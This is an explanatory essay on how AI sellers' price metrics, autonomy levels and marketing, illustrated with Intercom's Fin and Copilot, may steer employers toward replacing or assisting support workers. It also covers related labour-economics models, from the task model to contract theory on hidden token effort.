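# How AI Developers' Product Design and Pricing Steer Buyers Toward Replacing or Assisting Workers

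## What substitution, augmentation and price metrics mean

Companies that sell artificial intelligence to employers decide what unit to bill for, how much the product does before a person steps in, and what to tell buyers about staffing. These commercial decisions have little to do with how good the software is. Whether they affect how many people the buyer employs is an open question, and customer support is the easiest place to see why the question arises.

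In September 2026, Intercom, which makes software for support teams, listed two AI products on *Get the #1 AI Agent*, the price page for its AI agent Fin. Copilot, which helps support staff find answers and reply to customers, cost $35 per user per month. Fin, which answers customers itself, cost $0.99 per "outcome", typically a question it resolves. A manager who gives Copilot to 20 people pays $700 a month however many questions come in. With Fin, the bill depends on the number of outcomes, regardless of the team's size.

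### Task, job and employment

Substitution means that AI does work that someone was paid to do, or would have been hired to do, so the employer needs less labor for the same output. Augmentation means that AI makes people better or faster at work they still do, or lets them do new work. For example, Fin substitutes for staff when it closes a question that no employee has seen, while Copilot augments an employee when it finds the refund policy and the employee then writes to the customer.

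Substitution and augmentation describe what happens to a piece of work, so neither term alone predicts headcount. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, treat tasks as the building blocks of work, and *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that a job usually combines several tasks. A change in who does one task can therefore alter what remains for the person to do in the job, and the skill and pay that go with it. Employment is the number of people that employers hire, and it depends on both how the work gets done and how much customers buy.

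Cash machines, the usual illustration, took over a core task of bank tellers. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes the economist James Bessen, who estimated that they reduced the average urban branch from about 21 tellers to about 13. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. By Bessen's figures, a bank needed roughly 62 percent more branches to employ as many tellers as before. The University of Michigan's Ford School, in *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, reports that the number of US tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, though some of that growth came before the machines were common. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, starts in 1980 and describes teller employment as broadly stable until 2010 and falling after that, when mobile banking removed much of the reason to visit a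 branch.

Conversely, a tool that assists workers can reduce the number an employer needs. Suppose 20 support staff each answer 50 questions a day, 1,000 in all, and an assistant that drafts replies raises each person's output to 62.5. People still answer every question, but 16 can now do the work of 20. The employer keeps all 20 busy only if the number of questions grows by a quarter. In both examples, the number of workers needed equals the volume of output times the labor each unit takes, and the technology directly changes only the labor per unit. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about what they call labor-augmenting technologies, which make workers more effective at tasks they already do. An electric cable stripper helps an electrician finish sooner, but it doesn't guarantee that demand for electricians will rise.

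A job can change a great deal even if the number of workers stays the same. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an "Aviation Maintenance Automator", in which AI uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through inspecting and repairing an aircraft. A person is present at every step, but airlines would no longer need to pay for certified expertise, and technicians' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. Their "AMT Assistant" instead recommends tests and procedures to a trained technician, whose experience still matters. It extends what technicians can do, although the three economists concede that experienced technicians might face new competition from novices.

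They sort technologies into five classes and judge only one, technology that creates new tasks for people, unambiguously good for workers. The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, finds this unhelpful. They give a mixed verdict on tools that let less expert workers do what only experts could do before, and Gans points out that schools do the same thing. His larger complaint is that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do to workers, so it is hard to classify one in advance. That seems right, and it applies equally to labels such as "assistant" and "agent".

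Researchers also disagree on the vocabulary. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) codes a tool as having an "augmentation path" for a task only if the tool's help "still reduces human labor input" on a nontrivial share of the work. Augmentation in this sense implies less human labor on the task, so the label is not evidence that jobs are safe.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses similar terms for a different measure. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) sorts records of Claude's use into automation and augmentation by how the human and the model divide the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) explains that the automation share combines "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task, and "feedback loops", in which the user mainly reports results back until the output works. The augmentation share covers conversations in which the user learns something,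 refines a piece of work together with the model, or has it check work already done. "Automated use" and "augmented use" are safer names for these categories, because the unit is one conversation. If a press officer has Claude write a whole announcement and spends the afternoon calling journalists, the conversation counts as automated use, even though the press office may employ as many people as before.

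### What the seller decides

A price metric is the unit a seller bills for. The familiar one for subscription business software is the per-seat price, a fixed fee for each person who uses the product. According to the consulting firm Bain, it suited the product because most business software was valuable for making employees more productive, and the vendor's revenue grew as its customers added employees. A usage price is a fee for each unit consumed or action taken, whether or not it succeeds. For language models the unit is often the token, a fragment of text that may be shorter than a word. An outcome price is charged only when an agreed result occurs, such as a customer's question being resolved without a human. Zendesk, a competitor of Intercom, now sells plans of this kind too.

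Many products combine several metrics. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, describes these hybrids as layers: a subscription or seat that the customer buys first, an allowance that comes with it, and a unit that the seller meters. For instance, a company that runs Fin inside Intercom's own helpdesk pays at least $29 a month for each helpdesk seat, plus $0.99 for each outcome.

Under Fin's terms, a conversation is resolved if the customer requests no further help after Fin's last answer, which would seem to include customers who gave up. Intercom charges $0.99 for this outcome, and the same when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer has set up to end with a handoff to a human. A bill for 1,000 outcomes may therefore include cases that employees worked on.

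The seller's second decision is the interface, meaning how the product divides the work with a person. A copilot suggests or drafts while a person does the task and decides at each step. An agent carries out a task of many steps with little or no human input. (The customer support industry also calls its human staff "agents", so Intercom means people when it advertises Copilot as a way to increase "agent efficiency".) A third option is the API, a programming interface that lets a buyer build a model into its own software. The buyer then designs the screen its employees will see, or builds a process with no screen.

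The seller's pitch also sets the buyer's expectations. Intercom presents Copilot as a way for staff to save time and build stronger customer relationships. It promises Fin buyers that "your support costs go down" as Fin handles more conversations.

### Autonomy as a design decision

"Copilot" and "agent" are marketing words as well as technical ones, so a finer scale helps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, the paper keeps the model, tools, computer and user's request the same at every level. The request is for help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

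| Level | User's role | What the user does | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work | Suggests search terms, summarizes reports on demand, completes lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, can take over the agent's work at any time | Drafts the plan and reads reports while the user analyzes data |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, without a means to take over directly | Leads the work and asks which areas to explore further |
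| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on consequential actions | Picks the data and the methods, and stops only at obstacles it cannot clear |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch | Produces the finished report alone |

Feng and colleagues place the copilot at level 1. They distinguish autonomy from capability, by which they mean how well an agent performs on benchmark tests. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly treats capability as informing, but not determining, how much autonomy an organization allows an agent. Some scales do not separate the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists others that grade autonomy by the agent's task performance, or by the AI's role in the interaction.

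The separation is only partial, though, as the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level shows. An evaluator starts the agent with no human help and adds help round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate. A better model would need less help and so receive a higher level, even if its developer had changed nothing else. Capability seems to limit how high a level a product can usefully have, and the developer picks a level within that limit.

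Buyers also have some control over how a product is used. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 agents on the market and found that one product can span most of the scale, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses set up their own agents, requires a person to approve each action by default. The business can change this setting, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. So the developer sets a default and a range, and the buyer decides how to use the product within that range.

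On the scale, the "user" is whoever issues the request. When a shopper asks Fin about a late parcel, the user is the shopper, and the scale leaves out the employee who would once have answered. Fin could ask the shopper several questions and wait for approval before each step, and the employee would still have nothing to do.

### Model developers and application vendors

"Developer" covers two types of business. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. An application vendor, such as Intercom or HubSpot, builds a product for a particular kind of work, usually on top of someone else's model. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are both, selling API access to their models and subscriptions to their own apps.

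Model developers and application vendors have different incentives. A developer that bills by the token earns more with every extra step an agent takes, whether or not a person reads the result. For the vendor, those tokens are a cost. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarization task before it moved the task to a small Qwen model it had adapted. A vendor that charges by outcome bears that cost itself. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom initially accepted a loss, charging $0.99 for a resolution it expected to cost $1.21.

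Vendors that charge per seat risk losing revenue when their products replace workers. The payments company Stripe, which worked with Intercom on the billing for Fin, says that a business with 1,000 customer service employees might eventually need only 200. Under per-seat pricing, Intercom's revenue from that customer would shrink as its product improved. A model developer's revenue from per-token sales doesn't depend directly on how many people the customer employs, but its revenue from per-seat subscriptions does.

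### From the seller's choice to the payroll

For sellers to steer staffing, two things have to happen. The seller's choice of price metric, interface or pitch has to change how the buyer's employees use the product, for example whether they hand over whole cases or consult it while they work. That pattern of use then has to change staffing, through layoffs, unfilled vacancies or new hires. Each step needs its own evidence, because records of use can show that customers hand over complete tasks but don't cover payroll, and payroll records showing that a company shrank don't indicate what the AI was doing there.

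Either link can fail. A company might buy an agent but have its staff check every answer, in effect using it as an expensive copilot. Another might buy a copilot and still cut its team from 20 to 16. Or the time saved may go into work that nobody had got round to before, leaving the number of staff unchanged.

Even a clear difference between buyers would be hard to interpret, because a seller's choices about product design, pricing and advertising tend to go together. Intercom charges per person for Copilot, which leaves a person in charge, and advertises it as help for staff. It charges per outcome for Fin, which works alone, and advertises lower costs. If Fin's buyers turned out to have smaller support teams than Copilot's, the comparison could not separate the effect of the $0.99 price from the effects of Fin's ability to answer unaided and the advertised savings. A manager might well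 choose Fin because they had already decided to shrink the team, in which case the price metric would not have caused that decision.

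## How a price metric changes the arithmetic for buyer and seller

Real customers choose a product and its price metric together, so this section uses an imaginary firm that can buy the same product under several metrics. The firm has 100 support staff, who each cost $4,000 and close 600 cases a month. It also pays $100 a month per person for helpdesk software. In total, it spends $410,000 a month on 60,000 cases, or about $6.83 per case. These numbers, and everything calculated from them, are illustrative.

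The software company now offers a copilot that raises each employee's output by 15 percent, to 690 cases, for an extra $50 per person. With it, 87 people can do the work of 100, and the firm's monthly cost falls to $361,050. The firm would still need all 100 if case volume rose to 69,000.

The seller also offers an agent that settles half the cases without a person, at $0.99 per resolution. The buyer pays $29,700 for 30,000 resolutions a month and no longer needs 50 of its staff, who cost $205,000 a month including their software. It saves a net $175,300 a month, compared with $48,950 with the copilot.

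That saving is probably overstated, because an agent tends to settle the easy cases. If the easy half takes up only a third of the staff's time, the agent frees about 33 people. They cost $135,300 a month, still more than four times the agent's fee.

### What the seller earns

The software company starts with $10,000 a month from this customer, and its later revenue depends on the product and how the company charges for it.

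| What the firm buys | Staff needed | Firm's monthly cost | Seller's monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk software only | 100 | $410,000 | $10,000 |
| Copilot at $50 per person, 60,000 cases | 87 | $361,050 | $13,050 |
| Copilot at $50 per person, 69,000 cases | 100 | $415,000 | $15,000 |
| Agent included in the $100 seat | 50 | $205,000 | $5,000 |
| Agent at $0.99 per resolution | 50 | $234,700 | $34,700 |

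If the company includes the agent in the seat price, its revenue halves just when its product becomes most valuable to the customer. Customers often want to automate, as CX Today's *The $50 Billion Question* points out, so a vendor that charges per seat cannot count on them to keep their staff. Intercom faced this risk with Fin. Its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that "seats would not be viable".

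Under an outcome price, the seller gains instead of losing when the agent replaces an employee. Each additional replacement brings in $594 a month in resolution fees (600 cases at $0.99) and loses the seller one $100 seat, for a net gain of $494. An employee who stays and uses the copilot brings in an extra $50. The seller would therefore earn about as much by raising the agent's resolution rate from 50 to 55 percent as by selling the copilot to all 50 remaining employees.

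Under a strict outcome price, the seller also earns nothing extra when the agent looks up the order, finds the policy and leaves an employee to finish the case. The agent may have saved that employee several minutes, but there is no resolution to bill. But a seller can write a charge for assistance into the contract, as Intercom does when it charges for procedures that end in a handoff.

The seller also has to pay to run the agent. If each resolution cost the $1.21 that Intercom initially expected, the seller would lose $6,600 a month on 30,000 resolutions, more than the $5,000 it still collects from seats. It would do better to leave the customer with 100 seats and no agent, unless it expected models to become cheaper. The seller's incentive to promote replacement therefore depends on the cost of running the model as well as on the price metric.

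### How much the metric matters to the buyer

A per-seat price works like a small tax on employment. A firm that does without an employee saves the $4,000 in pay and the $100 seat fee, so the fee adds 2.5 percent to the cost of each employee. Economists measure employers' response with the own-wage elasticity of labor demand, the percentage change in employment when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive. At an elasticity of −1, a round number chosen for illustration, a 2.5 percent charge would remove two or three jobs in 100. At −0.5, it would remove about one. *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand* (Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch, 2014) compares 942 estimates from 105 studies and finds that they vary widely and that publication bias inflates them. The seat fee's effect could easily be smaller than a published estimate suggests.

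An outcome price, if anything, weakens a firm's incentive to automate. Every case that moves from an employee to the agent saves the firm $6.83 and costs it $0.99. With a flat monthly fee for the agent, the firm would keep all $6.83. Bain reports that about four in five vendors introducing AI pricing sell something close to this, which it calls capacity. The customer commits to a fixed amount, pays nothing extra for each additional case within it, and gets no refund for what it leaves unused.

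Neither effect is large next to the wage bill. The fee per resolution would have to rise almost sevenfold before the firm did better by keeping its people. The seller could collect the same $29,700 as a flat fee, as 49.5 cents for each of 60,000 attempted cases, or as an extra $594 on each of the 50 remaining seats, and the firm would still save $175,300. Once the agent works and the firm knows how well, the price metric gives the firm very little reason to employ more or fewer people.

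Before that point the metric matters more, because it determines who pays if the agent fails. At 49.5 cents per attempt, the firm pays $29,700 regardless of results, and it loses money if the agent settles fewer than about 7 percent of cases. At $0.99 per resolution, an agent that resolves nothing costs the firm nothing in fees. Bain's test of a true outcome price is who carries the risk of poor quality. O'Reilly told Stripe that customers in early 2023 were reluctant to pay for something that might not work. OpenAI has also begun to let some customers pay only when its AI succeeds, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs*, which cites a report by The Information in August 2026.

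Outcome pricing also makes the changeover cheaper. Bain gives the example of a $40,000 agent that could eventually replace an $80,000 sales representative. A customer testing the agent pays for both, so its costs rise by half. The support firm could run its agent alongside all 100 employees for an extra $29,700 a month, about 7 percent, and would owe that much only if the agent settled half the cases. An outcome price may therefore lead more firms to try an agent, or to try one sooner, even if it hardly affects how many people they keep afterwards.

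The seller takes on only the failures that the contract counts as failures. Fin's terms can treat a customer's silence as success. *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?*, by Intercom's competitor Macha, puts the wait at 24 hours. Suppose that in a tenth of the firm's 30,000 resolutions, the customer gave up and telephoned later. The firm would need five of its people back, at $20,500 a month, and would already have paid $2,970 for the false resolutions. Gupta lists gaming of the detection rule among the risks of outcome pricing. The consulting firm BCG describes a customer service vendor whose clients disputed whether issues had been resolved, and which now has an arbitration process.

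A price per task also makes it easy for the buyer to compare that price with a wage. A manager can set $0.99 against $6.83, but a $50 copilot looks like one more software subscription. O'Reilly says that Intercom's customers often know what a resolution costs them in human labor, and that Fin looks like very good value beside that cost. BCG similarly says that agents sold for a salary-like monthly fee make it easy to move money from the labor budget to software. This seems plausible, but both are impressions from people who sell or advise on pricing, and neither source tested whether the comparison changes staffing. In BCG's survey of IT buyers, 91 percent wanted only partially autonomous agents, so salary-like pricing had not led many of them to think of the product as an employee.

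### What the seller builds and promotes

In the example, the choice between copilot and agent changes the number of staff the firm needs by 37. Judging by the seat fee, the choice of price metric for the same agent changes it by two or three at most. So if price metrics have a large effect on employment, most of it must come from their influence on which product the seller improves and how hard the seller pushes it.

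Intercom's experience offers some support for this. O'Reilly told Stripe that the whole company now concentrates on resolution rates. The billing software company Sequence quotes her as saying that for everyone from sales to research and development, "it's all about getting Fin involved in more conversations". After customers found they had bought too many seats and too few resolutions, Intercom also changed its contracts to let them move spending from one to the other. If the imaginary firm had committed to 100 seats, the $5,000 a month for its 50 empty ones would buy about 5,050 resolutions. Without that option, the firm would have to wait until renewal to get some of the saving from a smaller team.

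But this is one company's account of itself, and the order of events makes it weaker evidence about the effect of pricing. By O'Reilly's account, Intercom rejected per-seat pricing because it already expected Fin to shrink support teams. Charging by outcome may have strengthened the company's interest in replacing human work, but it was not the reason Intercom built Fin.

One objection to the whole argument is that a seller losing seats can charge more for the ones that remain. BCG expects some vendors to raise the price of their core products, including per-seat licenses, in response to the cost of AI. The software company in the example would need to charge $200 a seat to earn $10,000 a month again from 50 people, and $694 a seat to match the $34,700 it earns with the outcome fee. At $694, the customer would still save $175,300. If the seller can renegotiate freely, it can take its share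 of the saving through whatever pricing unit suits both sides, so it has no reason to hold back an agent.

I find no decisive answer to this in the arithmetic alone, but higher seat prices have drawbacks. At $694, the charge for each employee rises from 2.5 percent of pay to about 17 percent, which gives the customer more reason to cut the next job. The seller would lose $694 each time the customer did so. A competitor could undercut the new price, and customers who barely use the agent would have to pay it too. BCG found that 40 percent of buyers named reducing seats as their main way to spend less on software, so many would presumably respond to a higher seat price by looking for seats to drop.

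The objection shows that a per-seat price need not stop a vendor from building agents, but the vendor's income then depends on changing its pricing before customers need fewer seats. Bain finds that most companies expanding beyond seats add new charges on top of them, and that only about 10 percent of the AI-native and hybrid vendors it studied rely on outcome-based charges. Outside customer support, few sellers have the strong incentive that the $0.99 fee creates.

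### Effort that the buyer cannot see

The metric also affects how much work the seller's system puts into each case. Economists call it moral hazard when a payer cannot observe a worker's effort and the worker can gain by cutting corners or padding the bill. The problem is much older than AI. *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026) describes hourly and fixed consulting fees as ways to cope with clients' inability to observe the work fully or verify its results.

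In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) apply the idea to the two common ways of charging for models. Per-token pricing gives the seller a reason to make the model wordy. Under a fixed subscription, every token costs the seller money, so the seller has a reason to settle for lower quality. If the support firm paid by the token, a case that took 4,000 tokens would bring in twice as much as one that took 2,000, even if the customer got the same refund. Under a subscription, the seller would prefer to use 2,000 tokens, and might prefer 1,000 even if the answer got worse.

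Under token prices, a dishonest provider could charge more by secretly lengthening a model's output. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways of doing this, and all five raised the bill substantially while leaving the answers about as useful. A provider could also misreport the number of tokens, since the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the user cannot know whether the count is right. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character, which removes the incentive to misreport how the text was split. These papers show what a provider could gain, but they don't show that any provider has overcharged users in these ways.

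Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give a real example involving subscriptions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model now set its own thinking time, and its default effort setting was medium. The two economists think these changes raised the provider's profit and made users worse off. The example fits their theory, but the changes were also meant to make the product faster, and Cherny's explanation doesn't show how much profit mattered.

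Their remedy is a contract that pays for performance. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out what such a contract does when the seller secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens. The buyer gives the seller a share *a* of the value of the result. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens *x* and then levels off:

accuracy = *M* × (1 − e^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the best accuracy the model can reach, and *k* is how quickly accuracy approaches *M* as tokens are added. If each token costs the seller *c*, the seller chooses the number of tokens, *x*, that maximizes *a* × accuracy − *cx*, with costs and accuracy measured in the same units of value. It adds tokens until its share of the gain from another token no longer covers that token's cost. If its share is below a minimum, *t* = *c*/(*Mk*), it does no work. Above that minimum, accuracy is *M* ×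 (1 − *t*/*a*), so a larger share leads the seller to use more tokens.

A larger share can also get the buyer a better model, but only past a threshold. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a cheap model can reach 60 percent accuracy and has a minimum share of 5 percent, while an expensive one can reach 90 percent and has a minimum of 10 percent. The seller will use the cheap model until its share reaches about 42 percent, then switch to the expensive one, raising accuracy from roughly 53 to 68 percent. A buyer paying a slightly smaller share would get almost none of that improvement.

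The support firm's $0.99 is about 14 percent of the $6.83 that a human resolution costs. With the invented models above, a seller paid that share would use the cheaper one. The threshold varies with costs, and competition for customers might push a real seller to the better model at a lower share. Still, paying by outcome doesn't guarantee the buyer the best available system. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that moral hazard disappears when the buyer can afford an inspection that reveals which model the seller used.

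Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest that if a few providers dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power will be able to negotiate outcome prices, and that if providers compete mainly on performance, most customers may keep paying for computing. They also consider a future in which outcome pricing spreads simply because customers like it.

These hidden choices matter for staffing because someone has to deal with the cases the AI handles badly. A simulation by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, suggests which cases those might be. One language model played an employee supervising another model that did the work. The researchers told some simulated employees to keep the interaction going and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost. On a set of real software repairs, the low-cost instruction cut average token use from 21,100 to 9,400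 and barely changed the success rate, which went from 48.8 to 48.2 percent. On the hardest repairs, though, success fell from 39.8 to 25 percent, because stopping early sometimes cut off useful revision.

Xu and colleagues gave their simulated employees these behaviors directly, so the experiment cannot show that a billing method would produce them. But a seller that charges by outcome has a similar reason to stop early, since it pays for every failed attempt itself. In the support firm, the seller would earn most by settling simple cases quickly and passing difficult ones to the remaining 50 employees, who could then no longer be expected to close 600 cases a month each.

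## Economic models of why developers build for replacement or assistance

A seller may earn far more from an agent than from a copilot, as the support firm's bill showed, but that is little evidence of whether companies across an economy build too many agents and too few assistants. Economists study that question with models of how firms divide work between people and machines. Many start from the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in a series of papers starting in 2018.

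### The task model

In the task model, production requires a range of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. When machines take over tasks from people, people have fewer tasks left (the displacement effect). But production also becomes cheaper, so firms produce more and need more labor for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines (the new-task or reinstatement effect).

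Workers' total pay equals output times labor's share of it. Automation therefore lowers the demand for labor when labor's share falls by a larger percentage than output rises. In the simplest version of the model, which holds the supply of workers and machines fixed, labor's share equals the share of tasks that people do, and the condition is:

ln(cost of the task when a person does it ÷ cost when a machine does it) < 1 ÷ labor's share

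Suppose people do 60 of every 100 tasks and machines take over one more. Labor's share of income drops from 60 to 59 percent, a fall of about 1.7 percent. If the machine halves the cost of the task, output rises by about 0.7 percent, so workers' total pay falls by about 1 percent. If it does the task for a tenth of the cost, output rises by 2.3 percent and total pay rises slightly. Total pay rises only if the machine costs less than about a fifth of what the person costs.

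The automation that harms workers most is mediocre and just cheap enough for a firm to buy, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. A very good agent may be better for labor overall than a barely adequate one, but this holds for a whole economy, where someone spends the savings. In a support department with a fixed number of questions, the agent only displaces workers, and any new work is likely to appear elsewhere.

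New tasks have created many jobs in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. New tasks can therefore restore labor's share of income without helping the people who lost their jobs.

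### Why developers might build too little for workers

The five classes of technology that Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish extend this task model, and most of their examples come from the electrician's trade.

| Technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
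| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling | Oximeter that lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a lab | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | May rise or fall |
| New task-creating | Fiber-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises | Rises |

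Better tools for existing work have an uncertain effect on workers' earnings because they can lower the price of that work. If the price of installing cable falls faster than the amount installed rises, installers earn less.

The three economists claim that companies invest too little in AI that makes expertise more valuable, and they blame buyers as well as developers. Managers in conflict with a union may want to depend less on its members. Workers with specialized knowledge can often earn more than they would elsewhere, and a manager can capture some of that extra pay by making them replaceable, even if this makes the firm less productive. Developers then build what these managers want.

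Developers also have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies have built their skills and sales operations around automation software for businesses, and start-ups that build on their platforms face similar pressures. This is path dependence, in which past investments make it profitable to continue in the same direction. The economists also blame an ideology in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, is the field's highest goal.

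The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI development goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that these failures "may lead to" underinvestment, while in the Brookings abstract they state that the failures do. The softer wording seems right. The economists also expect the market to correct itself eventually if developers are overlooking profitable products, so buyers' preferences alone don't explain a lasting shortage.

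Path dependence could explain a developer's bias toward replacing or assisting workers, but the direction of that bias depends on what the company already sells. An AI company that earns its money from automating work may see an assistant as a threat to that business, whereas a software vendor that charges per seat has more to lose from an agent.

Acemoglu and colleagues also offer a technical reason to expect more assistants. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while an assistant can make mistakes and still help. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. This argument weakens as agents become more reliable. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) reports that the best model in late 2023 resolved about 2 percent of a set of real software issues. By May 2025, the best score on a human-checked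 set of such issues was above 70 percent.

Erik Brynjolfsson had made a similar case in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. He argued that AI built to imitate people makes workers easier to replace and so weakens their bargaining power, while AI that extends what people can do keeps workers needed. The trap is that people who lose economic power may also lose the political power to change course. The essay held that technologists, executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to automate.

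### Testing "pro-worker" on a teaching tool

The three economists use "pro-worker" for technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans sees a paradox in this definition. Expertise earns a high wage partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives many people the same capability tends to lower that wage.

One of the economists' examples is a teaching aid that uses quiz answers and classroom observation to identify what each pupil finds difficult, then suggests how to regroup the class and what to teach each group. The economists consider it pro-worker because teachers would do more sophisticated work and develop new expertise, and schools might want to hire more teachers.

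A school with 600 pupils and 24 teachers has classes of 25. The same tool could affect its staffing in three ways. If the school uses the tool to teach in classes of 20, it needs 30 teachers. If the tool lets each teacher manage 30 pupils with the same results, the school needs 20. If the suggested lessons are clear enough for a less qualified assistant to deliver, the school might keep 24 adults and pay some of them less.

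In this example, Gans is right that you can't tell from the product which label applies. The economists nearly concede this when they compare an AI assistant for custodial workers with the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little and say the difference is in intention. Still, the developer's design affects which outcomes are likely. If the company had built a tutor that taught pupils directly, the school would have had much less reason to hire six more teachers.

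Gans prefers to start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels. That question is useful for reading the formal models, because only some of them include such a failure.

### Who gains from autonomous AI

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which people differ only in how much they know. Each worker meets a problem of random difficulty. A person with knowledge *z*, a number between 0 and 1, can solve that fraction of problems alone and can take the rest to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request uses up a fraction *h* of the solver's time, so one solver can support this many workers:

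*n* = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

If workers can solve half of their problems and each request for help takes half of a solver's time, one solver can support four workers. Less knowledgeable people therefore become workers, and the most knowledgeable become solvers.

In the model, AI has a fixed level of knowledge and more computing capacity than people can use. Autonomous AI can work on problems alone as well as give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise, like a copilot. The table shows wages calculated from the model's equations for an AI that can solve 85 percent of problems, assuming that help takes half of a solver's time and that knowledge is spread evenly across the population. A wage of 1 is the value of one solved problem.

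| Person | No AI | AI that only advises | AI that can also work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can solve no problems alone | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Can solve every problem | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

The least knowledgeable person does best with the copilot, and the most knowledgeable with autonomous AI. This is partly because an autonomous AI could produce 0.85 by itself, so a firm must pay that much to use it as an adviser. It can advise two complete novices, who then produce 1.70 between them, leaving the firm 0.85 for both wages after it pays for the AI. A copilot can only advise, so when there is spare computing capacity its price falls to zero and the novices keep everything they produce.

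The copilot competes with experts by giving the advice they used to sell. Autonomous AI also gives experts a cheap workforce to supervise. If autonomous AI is less capable, it competes with novices for routine work but gives them little useful advice, so novices can end up worse off than with no AI. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI than under a rule that AI may only advise, because that rule leaves some computing capacity idle.

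These results concern pay and provide almost no information about the number of jobs. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than people and AI together can do, so everyone has a job. In an extension where computing capacity exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

The division between novices and experts may also be too simple. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 software developers on the code-hosting site GitHub around the time they first used Claude Code. In the month of first use, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before. Among developers with similar levels of activity, those who had used few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as those who had used many. The increase seemed to depend on how much unfamiliar work a person had left to try. Some developers may have adopted the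 agent because they were already starting a project in a new language, so the figures don't show how much of the increase it caused. But they suggest that an agent can extend what a worker does as well as take work away.

### Why firms might automate more than is good for them

The market outcome in Ide and Talamàs's model is efficient, so the model can't explain what goes unpriced, which is Gans's question. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) proposes that the unpriced effect is the harm layoffs do to other firms, because workers are also customers and a firm that lays them off reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own.

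In their model, identical firms sell to a common market, and each decides what fraction of its tasks to automate. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a worker is paid $100 for a task that AI does for $30, so automating it saves the firm $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay, and workers spend half of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by $35. With seven firms sharing the market equally, the firm that automates the task loses only $5 of those sales.

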